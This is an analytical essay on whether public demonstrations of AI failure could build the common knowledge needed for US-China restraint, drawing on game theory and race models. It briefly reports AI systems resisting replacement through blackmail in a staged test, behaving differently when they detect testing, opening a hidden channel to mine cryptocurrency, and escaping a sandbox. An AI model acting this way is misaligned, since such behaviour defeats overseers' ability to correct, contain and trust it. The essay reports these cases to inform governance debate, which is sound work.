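# Can public demonstrations of AI failure create common knowledge that enables international coordination?

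## Why seeing AI fail might help states cooperate

Many people who worry about advanced artificial intelligence think that the United States and China will eventually have to agree on limits to it, but each has reasons not to hold back alone. One proposed solution is a public demonstration, an event that shows a danger to many people who can tell that others are watching too. If such an event showed AI going badly wrong, rival governments might find it easier to show restraint together. The usual precedent is *The Day After*, a 1983 American television film about nuclear war. Four years after the broadcast, the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty to scrap a whole class of missiles.

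The best-known recent version of the argument comes from Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin, co-founders of the Center for Humane Technology, a non-profit that became known for criticising social media. In March 2026, days before the documentary *The AI Doc*, in which they both appear, opened in American cinemas, they talked to three of its producers in the Center's podcast episode *A Conversation with the Team Behind "The AI Doc"*. Raskin said that "we need a Day After for AI", and that people everywhere would have to "feel the same thing at the same time" before they changed course.

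They say that more than a hundred million people watched the film in one night, and that Ronald Reagan, who also watched it, wrote in his diary that it had left him greatly depressed and came to believe that nobody could win a nuclear war. In their account, talks with the Soviets followed, then the treaty. Harris granted that the film "wasn't the magic bullet". On Nate Hagens's podcast The Great Simplification, the same month, he added that Soviet television also showed the film, uncut. This matters most between states, because each side had watched it and knew that the other had. Harris thought the Soviet broadcast happened in 1989. If so, it came two years after the treaty and can't have helped bring it about. The dates, and what changed Reagan's mind, need checking against the diplomatic record.

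In April, Tristan Harris put the choice more starkly in a conversation with the podcaster Sam Harris, *Escaping an Anti-Human Future* (transcribed by The Singju Post, 2026). He said the world will either get "a Chernobyl", an AI disaster that frightens governments into clamping down, or use foresight to set limits first. He wants the second, and hopes the documentary can help make it possible. Sam Harris thought a Chernobyl-scale event might be the best case now available, because he found it hard to imagine what else would get America and China to negotiate.

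At least one person in the industry apparently thinks so too. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who wrote a standard textbook on AI, told NDTV that the head of a leading AI company had privately called such a disaster the best case because "that would get governments to regulate". The executive is unnamed and the remark is secondhand, so it is weak evidence. Russell himself doesn't think governments should wait for one. At a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, he called it "a total dereliction of duty" for governments to let private companies gamble with everyone's lives (Fortune, 2026).

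### Knowing, and knowing that others know

Suppose a company is about to go out of business, and the finance director sends each of its fifty employees a private letter saying so. All fifty now know, which makes this shared knowledge, but any one of them may think that she alone got a letter.

Now suppose the director calls everyone into the canteen and reads the same letter aloud. Each employee learns that the other forty-nine have heard it and have seen her hear it, though she learns nothing more about the company's finances. She knows that they know, she knows that they know that she knows, and so on without end. This is common knowledge, which game theorists define exactly.

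The difference matters when people will act only if others do. An employee might be willing to confront the owners only if most of her colleagues joined her. She wouldn't do it after the letter, but she might after the meeting, provided she wanted to in the first place.

Her guess about what her colleagues think is a second-order belief, meaning a belief about other people's beliefs. It can be wrong even when everyone is right about the company. Suppose the director proposes a rescue plan. Most of the staff privately think it is hopeless, but each of them takes the others' silence for support. Psychologists call this pluralistic ignorance. A show of hands would be enough to change what happens next, and nobody in the canteen would need persuading.

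Harris draws on all of these ideas. He told Sam Harris that the first step is common knowledge "in the Steven Pinker sense" (Pinker is a psychologist who has written about the concept). He said people who worry about AI have an "almost alienating experience" because everyone around them behaves as if nothing were coming. He thinks there is an "invisible consensus" against the present course, and he cites the movement to keep children off social media as a precedent. He says many people already disliked what the platforms were doing but kept quiet for fear of looking hostile to progress.

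Harris's evidence about AI is weaker. He cited an NBC News poll in which 57 percent of Americans said that the risks of AI outweigh the benefits. This shows what people think, but pluralistic ignorance also requires them to underestimate how many others agree, which pollsters have to ask about separately.

He also treats two different problems as one. He asked what share of the world's leaders had heard about an AI model that went rogue during training at the Chinese company Alibaba, and Sam Harris guessed that it was minuscule. If that's right, most leaders lack ordinary knowledge of the incident, and a confidential briefing would fix that. Common knowledge solves the other problem, in which leaders have been briefed but can't tell whether their rivals have been briefed too, or took the briefing seriously.

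### What counts as a demonstration

AI Impacts' *Examples of Warning Signs* (2023), a research group's survey of past technologies, lists half a dozen overlapping terms for such signs and notes that people use them inconsistently. On one definition, a "warning shot" must itself be a global catastrophe. A "fire alarm" is anything that creates common knowledge that the time to act has come, even if it hurts nobody. Most people who talk about AI warning shots use the term more loosely, to mean an event that falls short of a global catastrophe but makes a much larger danger vivid.

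At least five different things go under these names, and they don't work in the same way.

*The Day After* was fiction, which can show a huge audience, in one evening, something that has never happened. But viewers also know that somebody made it up. Daniel Kwan, one of the producers who talked to Harris and Raskin, saw a further difficulty, which is that nuclear war has one basic worst case to put on screen, whereas with AI "you could make a million movies". *The AI Doc* doesn't fit neatly with fictional films because it is a documentary built on interviews with more than forty people. Nothing in it is made up, but much of it is people describing a danger.

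Researchers can also stage a test. Harris's main example is an experiment by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. The experimenters gave a model access to an invented company's emails, which showed that the company planned to replace it and included a compromising exchange between two employees. The model used blackmail to try to avoid being replaced. Models from other developers did the same in 79 to 96 percent of runs, by Harris's figures. The great advantage of a staged test is that sceptics can repeat it, but they can also object that someone arranged it. Harris reports that when people show the result to the White House, they are told that the testers coaxed the model. Anthropic has since trained away much of the blackmail, he said, but models now often recognise when they are being tested and change their behaviour, so a reassuring result is weaker evidence than it used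 to be.

A real accident avoids the objection that someone coaxed the AI into failing. In the Alibaba case, according to Harris, the company's security staff noticed a burst of odd network traffic and traced it to a model in training, which had opened a hidden channel to the outside world and started mining cryptocurrency. But the incident did so little visible harm that hardly anyone heard of it, so it wasn't a public demonstration, however much it alarmed those who knew. Chernobyl, by contrast, spread radioactive contamination across Europe.

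Companies also disclose dangerous behavior and capabilities in their own models. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that it would not release its Claude Mythos model publicly because the model was too good at finding security holes in other people's software. Harris added that the model had broken out of a sealed test environment and emailed the engineer in charge. Outsiders learn of such things from the developer, which decides what to publish and when, so a foreign government may wonder whether a disclosure is meant to warn others or to promote the model.

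The last kind is an insider's public warning. *The AI Tipping Point* (Perrigo, 2026) described how Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September 2026 drew attention to AI safety. Harris had earlier pointed to the public resignation letter of Mrinank Sharma, a safety researcher at the same company. In these cases the audience sees someone with inside knowledge give up a job, rather than seeing an AI do something. That is decent evidence that the person is sincere, but weaker evidence about the technology. A doubtful general in Beijing could have the blackmail test rerun on a Chinese model, but he has no similar way to check the claims in a resignation letter.

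### What counts as cooperation

"Coordination" stretches just as far, and Harris's own examples run from the nearly trivial to the very hard.

Talks are the easiest form of coordination. American and Chinese researchers already hold unofficial meetings on AI safety, known as Track 2 dialogues, but Harris complained that these take place at a low level, without the blessing of either country's leaders. The next easiest form is a crisis channel, a standing line the two governments could use when something goes wrong. Harris proposed a "red line phone", modelled on the nuclear hotline, over which each side would tell the other about cases like Alibaba's.

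A non-binding pledge goes further, since it commits each side publicly. Harris's favourite example dates from 2024, when the US and Chinese governments affirmed, in statements after a meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping, that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Harris describes this as an agreement, signed by both men, to keep AI out of the control of nuclear weapons, but the governments only issued statements, and neither accepted any inspection. The hardest grade is a binding agreement with verification, such as the 1987 missile treaty, which gives each party a way to check that the others keep to it.

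Tristan Harris told Sam Harris that if the right people all knew about the rogue-AI cases, then "even without a formal agreement or treaty, we would do something else". A few weeks earlier, he had told Hagens that there has to be some kind of global agreement, treaty or guardrail, because national laws can't fully end the competition. Governments would have to do much less to bear out the first claim than the second, and evidence for the first, such as a summit or a hotline, wouldn't be evidence for the second.

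He also cites rivals that cooperated: India and Pakistan on the waters of the Indus, the Americans and Soviets on smallpox, and some 190 countries on the ozone layer. These cases are good evidence that hostility doesn't rule out cooperation, but whether a public demonstration contributed has to be judged separately for each.

### From a frightening event to a treaty

Spelled out in full, the hopeful story has six steps:

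1. People see the event, including the people who make decisions.
2. They believe it, and don't put it down to a trick, a fluke or a sales pitch.
3. They know that others around them have seen and believed it.
4. This knowledge crosses borders, so that leaders in Washington and Beijing each know what the other has taken in.
5. Each side now finds restraint worthwhile, provided that the other holds back too.
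6. The two sides reach an agreement that each can check.

Even if each of the six steps had an 80% chance of following from the one before (an invented figure, for illustration), the whole sequence would happen only about a quarter of the time. Milder forms of cooperation don't need all six steps. Talks can start after the first two or three, and a hotline doesn't require anyone to give anything up.

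The third and fourth steps are easy to confuse. A full cinema in Kansas can create common knowledge among the people in it, but that knowledge doesn't extend to a Chinese official who doesn't know whether the White House cared. This is why the Soviet broadcast matters so much to Harris's version of the story.

Harris himself gives a serious reason to doubt the fifth step. In a nuclear standoff, he said, each side can assume that the other also considers annihilation the worst outcome, but AI developers may not think that way. A developer who believes the race is unstoppable feels no guilt about joining it, and may prefer a catastrophe caused by his own company to one caused by a rival. Such a developer could fully understand the danger, know that all his rivals understood it too, and still race.

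Russell's reading of the industry is more encouraging. In Noema's *AI Has Entered The 'Loss Of Control' Transition*, he says that Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind both want to stop, but will do so only if everyone else agrees to. People in that position lack assurance that the others will stop too. Still, these are company heads talking about companies, and it is easy for them to say they would stop if everybody else did. Governments also have military concerns, so they may see the matter differently.

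At the sixth step, fear can give both sides a motive to sign an agreement, but it doesn't give either side a way to catch the other cheating.

### The case against waiting for a warning shot

The most direct opposition comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want governments to halt the most advanced AI research now. In *Will there be warning shots?*, from the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they advise against "praying for a minor catastrophe that wakes people up".

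One of their reasons is that a clear warning may never come. AIs had already lied to their makers and tried to escape in laboratory settings, and the world's response, as of August 2025, was "a collective shrug". Each later attempt will be slightly more competent than the last and therefore old news. (The shrug has weakened since: Perrigo found growing alarm inside the industry a year later, along with a struggle to turn warnings into action.)

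Yudkowsky and Soares also expect people to learn the wrong lesson from an AI disaster. An AI that could really overpower humanity wouldn't fail on its first attempt, so any disaster that people survive will probably involve a much weaker system. If terrorists used a chatbot to build a biological weapon, AI companies might reply that the world needs better AI quickly to defend against pandemics. Large shocks also don't reliably produce sensible policy. In August 2025, they found research that makes viruses more dangerous continuing largely unrestricted around the world, even though the mere possibility that COVID-19 came from a laboratory might have been expected to end it.

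In *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a paper for the London policy institute Chatham House, Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) take nearly the opposite view of crises. They judge that progress on binding international rules has stalled, and suggest that rapid progress may be politically feasible only once the consequences of inaction become too severe, for instance after AI failures freeze the financial markets or an autonomous weapon crosses a red line. But they don't recommend simply waiting for a crisis either, and they devote a long chapter to preparing for one.

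The two camps, then, largely agree about preparation. Yudkowsky and Soares even allow that a minor disaster could lead to a ban on superintelligence, if people in government already wanted one and were ready to act. They cite the invasion of Iraq, which officials who already favoured it pushed through after the September 11 attacks, although Iraq had almost nothing to do with the attacks. The camps disagree about whether governments can act before a crisis. Harris and Raskin side with Yudkowsky and Soares on that question, and Tristan Harris told Sam Harris that he wasn't convinced anyone would still be able to steer after an AI Chernobyl. He and Raskin are betting that a film publicising AI tests and accidents can produce the reaction that those events mostly failed to produce by themselves.

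## Game theory of common knowledge

A government that understands a danger may still take the risk because it doubts that its rival will hold back. Whether a public demonstration could remove that doubt depends on what each side needs to know about the other, a question economists and philosophers have studied since the 1960s.

### Two states hunting a stag

Suppose the United States and China must each decide, without seeing the other's decision, whether to race towards more powerful AI or to show restraint. The payoffs below are invented. Higher is better, and the American payoff comes first.

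| | China restrains | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US restrains** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **US races** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts, while any of them could catch a hare alone. Both countries prefer mutual restraint to any other outcome. If the United States is sure that China will restrain itself, it gets 4 by doing the same and 3 by racing, so it has no reason to cheat. But if China races, the United States gets 0 by restraining itself and 2 by racing.

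Let q be the probability that the US president assigns to China restraining itself. The expected payoff is 4q from restraint and 3q + 2(1 − q), or 2 + q, from racing. Restraint is the better choice only if 4q is greater than 2 + q, so q must be above 2/3. A president who put q at 60% would expect 2.4 from restraint and 2.6 from racing, and so would race despite knowing the danger and wanting both countries to stop. China's leaders face the same calculation, and they also have to consider what the president expects them to do.

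If the payoff for racing alone were 5 instead of 3, the game would be a prisoner's dilemma. Each country would race even if it were certain the other would hold back, so publicity alone couldn't help.

In *Rational Ritual*, Chwe (2001) describes a scene from Richard Wright's autobiographical novel *Black Boy* as a stag hunt. A white foreman tells Wright that Harrison, another black employee, is waiting to attack him with a knife, and tells Harrison the same about Wright. Neither man is angry, but when they meet in the basement Harrison has an open knife in his pocket. Chwe adds that Harrison might have carried the knife even if he had known that Wright wasn't angry. To leave it behind, he would also have needed to know that Wright knew Harrison wasn't angry.

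### Knowledge without end

Doubts like Harrison's can go on for any number of layers. The philosopher David Lewis took up the problem in *Convention* (1969), where he asked how people settle on a shared practice that none of them would follow alone. They often rely on precedent. If a telephone call drops and the caller happens to ring back, the other person will wait the next time a call drops.

Lewis based common knowledge on a state of affairs that gives everybody reason to believe both the fact itself and that everybody else has reason to believe this state of affairs holds. Nobody has to think through an endless list of thoughts. For example, two people who make eye contact as an alarm goes off both know they are doing so, and each can derive as many further layers of knowledge as needed. In practice they don't derive any, because they know from experience what eye contact means.

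*Agreeing to Disagree* (Aumann, 1976) defined common knowledge mathematically. For each person, the set of all possible situations is divided into groups that contain situations the person can't tell apart. A person knows an event if it happens in every situation in the group that contains the true one. The knowledge operator K turns an event E into KE, the set of situations in which everybody knows E. Since KE is also an event, applying K again gives KKE, the set of situations in which everybody knows that everybody knows E. E is common knowledge in the situations that belong to all of the sets KE, KKE, KKKE and so on.

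A quicker way to check whether E is common knowledge is to start from the true situation, move to any situation that one person can't rule out, then to any that the other person couldn't rule out from there, and keep alternating. E is common knowledge if it holds in every situation reachable this way.

Chwe gives an example in which two people both hear an invitation and want to accept it, but don't because one of them doesn't know whether the other heard. They are colleagues riding home on a crowded bus when a friend calls from the pavement, inviting them both for a drink. Each would like to go, but only with the other. The woman at the back can see that the man at the front is awake and has heard, but he is facing away from her and doesn't know whether she is awake. Getting off together is worth 6 to each of them, staying on the bus is worth 4, and getting off alone is worth 0. He gives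 even odds that she is awake, so getting off is worth at most 3 to him and he stays. She can work this out, so she stays too.

They would not have had this problem if they had been face to face. Aumann observes that an event becomes common knowledge between two people when both are present and see each other there.

His main result is that two people who start with the same assumptions but receive different evidence cannot have different estimates of a probability if those estimates are common knowledge between them. The proof takes the smallest set of situations that no path of the kind just described can leave. Each person's estimate is constant throughout that set, so both estimates must equal the average for the whole set.

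Knowing each other's probability estimates isn't enough to make two people agree. Aumann gives an example with four equally likely situations in which one person estimates the probability of an event at 1/2 and the other at 1/3. Each knows the other's estimate, but the person whose estimate is 1/3 can't tell whether the other knows it.

The theorem's conditions are rather demanding when applied to AI. Suppose American and Chinese officials watched the same test, told each other how likely they now thought a catastrophe was, and believed each other. If their estimates still differed, they must have started from different assumptions, or at least one side must have thought the other reasoned badly. Aumann allows for both, and reports a suggestion by the psychologist Amos Tversky that people may disregard information they find unpleasant. Rivals may also struggle to believe each other, since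 each might gain from exaggerating or hiding its fear.

### A hundred confirmations

Governments can fail to coordinate even when each knows what the other knows, and repeated private messages may not solve the problem. Rubinstein (1989) showed why in *The Electronic Mail Game*. The version below keeps his design but uses the stag hunt's payoffs.

Suppose the AI that both countries are developing is equally likely to be harmless or dangerous. If it is harmless, racing earns 2 and restraint earns 0, whatever the other country does. If it is dangerous, the payoffs are those in the table. Only Washington finds out which. When the AI is dangerous, Washington's computer automatically sends a warning to Beijing's, which automatically confirms it. Washington's computer confirms the confirmation, and so on. Each message has a 1% chance of being lost, and the exchange stops when one is. Each government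 sees how many messages its own computer has sent, then chooses whether to race or show restraint.

1. Beijing has received nothing. Almost certainly (about 99%) the AI is harmless and Washington never wrote, so Beijing races.
2. Washington has sent a warning and received no confirmation. Either the warning went missing or the confirmation did. A missing warning is slightly more likely, because a confirmation can go missing only if the warning got through. If the warning went missing, Beijing has received nothing and is racing. Washington can therefore be at most 49.75% confident of Chinese restraint. It needs more than two-thirds, so it races.
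3. Beijing has received the warning, confirmed it and heard no more. It now knows about the danger. But the odds are slightly better than even that its confirmation went missing, which would leave Washington in the position described in step 2. Beijing races.
4. Washington has received a confirmation, acknowledged it and heard no more. The odds are slightly better than even that the acknowledgement went missing, which would leave Beijing in the position described in step 3. Washington races.

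The same reasoning applies at the tenth message and at the ninetieth. If one message in a hundred goes missing, an exchange lasts a hundred messages on average. By then each government knows of the danger, knows that the other knows, and so on through dozens of layers, yet both still race. Racing is the only equilibrium, meaning the only set of choices that neither government would want to change alone.

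A single announcement to both governments' envoys, in a room where they can see each other, would work better than all those messages. Neither side would have to worry about whether its last message arrived, and mutual restraint would become an equilibrium.

Rubinstein called the example paradoxical, and few real people would behave like this. Someone with fifty confirmations on the screen would probably go ahead. (Laboratory tests of how people respond to public and private messages come later.) But *Faulty Communication*, a paper on variations of the game, found that the same failure occurs with more realistic timing, and also with more than two players who meet publicly but never all together. A round of bilateral summits would fit that description.

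The failure depends on who tells whom. *Coordination in an email game without "almost common knowledge"* (2003) adds a mediator who informs both players in the same way, instead of leaving one to inform the other. Suppose the mediator sends each government its own warning, and each warning has a 1% chance of getting lost. A government that receives one is 99% sure that the other has too, which is far above the two-thirds they need, so both can restrain themselves. They coordinate better than they would after a hundred confirmed emails, even though they know much less about each other's knowledge.

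### How near is near enough

Perfect common knowledge may be impossible in practice, since there may always be someone who wasn't paying attention. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* presents several weaker versions as more plausible models. The most useful comes from Monderer and Samet's *Approximating common knowledge with common beliefs* (1989), which replaces knowledge with a level of confidence p, say 95%. An event is common p-belief if everyone is at least that sure of it, everyone is at least that sure that everyone else is, and so on without end.

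Common p-belief can also be checked without an infinite list. An event is p-evident if, whenever it happens, everyone is at least p sure that it has happened. A fact is common p-belief if some p-evident event has happened that makes everyone at least p sure of the fact. When both of the mediator's warnings arrive, each government is 99% sure that both have arrived. The arrival of both warnings is therefore 99%-evident, and the danger is common 99%-belief.

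In the stag hunt, common 95%-belief that the AI is dangerous can be enough for coordination. Each government can then be at least 90% sure both that the AI is dangerous and that the other government has the matching belief. This is well above the two-thirds threshold, so each can restrain itself expecting the other to do the same.

Rubinstein's emails produce many layers of certainty, but not common belief of this kind. At the end of every exchange, one side thinks it slightly more likely than not that the other is one step behind. So no event that includes the danger and excludes the harmless case is 51%-evident, and the danger never becomes common 51%-belief.

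*Approximate common knowledge revisited* (Morris 1999) describes iterated p-belief, which is easily mistaken for common p-belief but is weaker. Under iterated p-belief, I might be 99% sure of the danger, 99% sure that you are 99% sure of it, 99% sure that you are 99% sure that I am, and so on forever, and the same is true of you. Each of these beliefs is about one person at a time, while common p-belief requires each of us to be confident that *both* of us believe. This is a stronger requirement because someone can be 60% sure of each of two things without being 60% sure that both are true.

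One of Morris's examples has six equally likely situations and a belief threshold of 60%. In one of the six, every one-person-at-a-time chain holds, but by the third layer of the joint version one person's confidence has fallen to one in three. More generally, he shows that for any p short of certainty, an event can be iterated p-belief almost all the time without ever being common belief at any level above one half. If the number of possible situations is limited, a high enough level of iterated belief does guarantee common belief. But with six situations, his bound requires iterated belief of more than 99.8% to guarantee common 90%-belief.

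More information can destroy common belief. If neither government has inside information and both think the danger is 99% likely, they have common 99%-belief. In Morris's example, each party then receives partial information that overlaps as in Rubinstein's exchange, and the common belief disappears in every situation. A private back channel set up after a public demonstration could, in principle, weaken the common belief that the demonstration created.

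Morris also reports a bound, which he had proved earlier with the economist Atsushi Kajii, for events made up of one part per side, where each side can observe its own part. If such an event happens 99% of the time, it is common 40%-belief at least 97% of the time, however the information is arranged. The guarantee weakens as the confidence each side needs rises towards one half, and above one half there is none. Each side in the stag hunt needs two-thirds confidence, so the way the news travels can decide the outcome.

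Aumann's theorem also has an approximate version. If two people with the same starting assumptions have common p-belief about each other's estimates, those estimates can differ by at most 1 − p. Neeman (1993) proved this in *A Note on Approximating Agreeing to Disagree Results with Common p-Beliefs*, halving Monderer and Samet's earlier bound. With p at 95%, the two estimates could differ by up to five percentage points.

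### Why broadcasts and ceremonies are public

Chwe's book argues that rallies, coronations and hit television programmes work the same way as the canteen meeting. He calls the message "content" and the audience's awareness of one another "publicity", and thinks scholars of ritual have focused mostly on content.

The distinction is easiest to see when two messages have the same content. Before the 1996 Republican caucuses in Iowa, callers working for Bob Dole's campaign phoned more than ten thousand voters to attack a rival's tax plan. A spokesman defended the calls by saying they mirrored the campaign's television ads. Chwe replies that someone who gets a phone call has little idea whether anyone else got one, whereas someone who sees a television ad knows that others are watching it.

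Chwe's best-known case is Apple's launch of the Macintosh during the 1984 Super Bowl, the American football final. The machine was incompatible with other personal computers, so buyers had to care whether other people would buy one, and each viewer could tell that a vast number of others had just heard of it too. Chwe found that most Super Bowl advertisements were for products whose appeal similarly depends on other buyers, and that popular programmes charge advertisers more per viewer than obscure ones. His theory predicts this, though advertisers might value a large simultaneous audience for other reasons.

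Television still creates common knowledge less effectively than a meeting does. Chwe points out that people sitting in an inward-facing circle can see whether the others are paying attention. Viewers at home have to infer this from the programme's fame. In Monderer and Samet's terms, the viewers have common p-belief, and p depends on how sure each can be that the people who matter were watching. For an international audience, p could be quite low unless each government deliberately lets the other know that it watched.

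Viewers also have to know how others *understood* what they saw. Chwe discusses the "Daisy" advertisement that Lyndon Johnson's campaign ran in 1964, in which a little girl's counting of petals turns into a countdown to a nuclear explosion. The advertisement never mentioned Johnson's opponent, Barry Goldwater, but many viewers already feared that he might use nuclear weapons, and those who felt that fear could tell that others felt it too. This worked because the audience shared a political background. Chwe remarks that the subjects of a fourteenth-century Javanese king wouldn't have known what to make of Elizabeth I's royal processions. If an AI system failed spectacularly, Americans might see a machine out of control while Chinese officials saw a careless American company, so they wouldn't have common knowledge of any danger.

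A fictional film can help people settle on a common response to a danger. Lewis imagined telling a friend a story about two people who lose each other in the subway and meet again at Charles Street. If the two friends are later separated in the same way, they might both head for Charles Street, whether or not the story was true. "A fictive precedent would be as effective as an actual one," he wrote. But the friends already want to meet, and neither doubts that the station exists, so the example doesn't show whether a film can convince a sceptic that the danger is real.

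### Why public signals carry extra weight

Morris and Shin (2002), in *Social Value of Public Information*, ask how much notice people take of public news when they also have private information. In their model, everyone wants to act in a way that fits the facts, and also wants to be close to what everyone else does. Let α be the precision of the public signal (one divided by the variance of its error), β the precision of each person's private signal, and r, between 0 and 1, the importance of matching others. In equilibrium each person gives the public signal this share of the weight:

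α / (α + β(1 − r))

If the two signals are equally precise, someone who cared only about the facts would weight them equally. The public signal gets two-thirds of the weight when r is 1/2 and five-sixths when r is 0.8.

The players in the model are rational. My private signal helps me estimate the danger, but it is less useful for estimating what you think, because you haven't seen it. The public signal helps with both. My private signal is even less useful for estimating what you think I think, and after enough rounds of this reasoning only the public signal matters.

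A public demonstration should influence people more than its quality as evidence would justify. This helps anyone who wants to stage one, but it also applies to misleading demonstrations. If a company put on a widely watched display of a well-behaved model, governments might rely on it too heavily even if their own experts had found something worse. Morris and Shin call public information a "double-edged instrument" and show that making it more precise can sometimes leave people worse off.

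A slightly better public signal does harm only if r is above 1/2 and β/α is greater than 1/((2r − 1)(1 − r)). That expression is smallest when r is 3/4, where it equals 8, so private information has to be more than eight times as precise as the public signal. Svensson (2005), in a reply with the same main title, *Social Value of Public Information*, argued that the model is "actually pro transparency". The warning also should not be carried over directly to AI, because Morris and Shin assume that matching others brings no benefit to society, since one person's gain is another's loss. In a stag hunt, everyone gains when all players match on restraint.

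### Both outcomes survive

Even if both governments watch the demonstration, each sees the other watching, and the danger becomes common knowledge in the strictest sense, the payoffs in the table stay the same. Mutual restraint is an equilibrium because a country that raced alone would get 3 instead of 4, but so is mutual racing, because a country that stopped alone would get 0 instead of 2. Chwe's appendix contains the same result. Even when his two passengers are looking at each other and have both heard the invitation, it is stable for each to stay on the bus because the other is staying.

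The governments have learned that the AI is dangerous, but to choose restraint, each must also be more than two-thirds confident that the other will hold back. A government that had no idea what its rival would do, and so put the chance of the rival holding back at one half, would get 2 on average from restraint and 2.5 from racing.

Promises are of limited help because a country that has secretly decided to race would also promise restraint, and its rival knows this. The racing country still prefers its rival to restrain itself, since it then gets 3 instead of 2.

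Thomas Schelling, the economist whose work Lewis drew on, described another way for people to arrive at the same choice. People asked where they would meet someone in New York at an agreed time, but with no agreed place, tend to pick somewhere like Grand Central Station or the Empire State Building. Schelling called such obvious choices focal points, and noted that where none exists, somebody can create one with a dramatic suggestion. Chwe gives the example of Leipzig in 1989. For years a church in the city centre had held peace prayers every Monday at five, followed by small protests, so everyone knew when and where to turn up. The crowds grew from under a thousand to as many as 325,000. A demonstration of AI risk could make restraint a focal point, but only if the audience came away with the same idea of what to stop doing, which a frightening film doesn't provide by itself.

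The content of the demonstration also matters because it can change the payoffs. Suppose both governments learn that any race does 2 points of damage to everybody, even if only one of them races. Racing alone now pays 1, mutual racing pays 0 and restraint alone pays −2. The confidence a government needs that its rival will hold back falls from two-thirds to 40%. That is below one half, so a government with no idea what its rival would do should now restrain itself, and Rubinstein's chain of doubt doesn't start. If they learn instead that only a race between the two does the damage, the threshold falls further. Mutual racing then pays 0, the same as restraint alone, so restraint is the better choice if there is any chance that the rival will hold back. But the threshold stays at two-thirds if each government concludes that only the other side's AI is dangerous, because it then expects to lose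 2 points whenever its rival races, whatever it does itself.

If any race does the damage, a government that fully expects its rival to race still does better by racing too, because it gets 0 by racing and −2 by stopping alone.

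## Models of rival AI developers

People who think nobody can stop the AI race usually describe it as a prisoner's dilemma, which publicity alone can't solve. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in 2024 that hopes for a safety treaty seemed "fanciful". He argued that a government that took AI seriously enough to fear it would also see that falling a few months behind could mean staying behind for good. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an August 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, quotes him and replies that the type of game depends on how likely a disaster is and how bad it would be.

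### A prisoner's dilemma with a shared loss

If a country that races alone gets 5 instead of 3, the stag hunt becomes a prisoner's dilemma. If racing also endangers everyone, both countries lose D whenever at least one of them races. D is an expected loss, so a 10% chance of losing 20 points counts as 2.

| | China restrains | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US restrains** | 4, 4 | −D, 5 − D |
| **US races** | 5 − D, −D | 2 − D, 2 − D |

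Let q again be the probability that the US president assigns to China restraining itself. Restraint is worth 4q − D(1 − q) on average, and racing is worth 5q + 2(1 − q) − D. Restraint is therefore the better choice only if

q > 2/(1 + D)

If D is below 1, no probability of Chinese restraint is high enough, and the game is still a prisoner's dilemma. If D is 2, the president needs to be more than two-thirds sure of Chinese restraint, as in the stag hunt. If D is 3, any probability above one half is enough.

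The loss, D, affects the United States' choice only if China restrains itself. In that case the United States can prevent the loss by also restraining itself. Racing instead changes its payoff by 1 − D, so it is worse off racing if D is above 1. If China races, both countries suffer the loss whatever the United States does, so D doesn't affect the comparison and racing is 2 points better than restraint. Mutual racing is therefore an equilibrium however large D is.

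A demonstration that raised both governments' estimates of D from 0.5 to 3 would turn a hopeless game into one they could solve. But a president who put q at 40% would still race.

Each government also has to know that the demonstration persuaded the other. Suppose the president believes that D is 3, but sees a 60% chance that China's leaders think it is below 1. Leaders who think that will race regardless of what they expect America to do, so q can't be higher than 40%. The best argument for making a demonstration public is that it could remove this doubt. That would raise the upper limit on q, but q could still be low.

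*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a report for the research organisation RAND, presents a similar model. Two countries choose between careful and accelerated development of artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as AI that can substitute for human thinking in most or all economic and military tasks. Developing AGI first is worth A, and developing it second is worth B. If only one country accelerates, the careful one has a chance x, below one half, of developing AGI first. Both countries lose c if either accelerates.

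Accelerating against a careful rival raises a country's chance of winning from 1/2 to 1 − x, a gain worth (0.5 − x)(A − B). If this gain is larger than c, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If it is smaller, careful development by both countries is also an equilibrium. Accelerating against a rival that is also accelerating brings the same gain, and c again does not affect the choice. Being careful is therefore the better choice only if q is greater than the gain divided by c. Abraham and colleagues conclude that the two countries would need ways to establish common knowledge of the risks and to verify each other's commitments.

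In another version of the model, the countries choose repeatedly until AGI arrives, so each can punish the other for accelerating. Cooperation is easier to sustain if AGI is unlikely to arrive in any given round and careful development brings large benefits in the meantime. This is a problem for anyone relying on a late warning, because a failure alarming enough to impress governments may also be a sign that AGI is close, leaving the countries little time to reward or punish each other.

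Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, had already called the race a "trust dilemma". They argued that the race is extremely dangerous under the same assumptions used to justify it, namely that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage and that states put survival first. In the LessWrong post's model, the prisoner's dilemma becomes a stag hunt once the chance of doom passes 10% if doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, or 50% if doom is as bad as winning is good.

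The answer depends on how much a few powerful people value superintelligence. A commenter on *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* pointed out that a ruler might see it as a way to live more or less forever instead of dying of old age. Such a ruler would need to see a much more frightening demonstration before agreeing to coordinate.

In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) add a gap in capability between the rivals to their model. They find a situation they call Subversion, in which the leading country is frightened enough to pause, but the one behind sees the pause as its chance and races. When the two are almost level, the danger has to look especially bad before either will stop. Roussel and colleagues stress that decisions depend on the *perceived* harm of losing control, and they cite open letters and opinion polls as signs that it is rising. Letters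 and polls are rather indirect evidence, since the players in the model are governments.

### The suicide region

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, comes to nearly the opposite conclusion about warning shots. Two countries are close to deploying AGI, and whichever does so first is the leader. The AGI is worth V if it is safe, which has probability π. If it isn't, both countries lose D. Deployment costs the leader I, and the follower gets a share S of the value. Their expected payoffs are:

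- Leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I
- Follower: SπV − (1 − π)D

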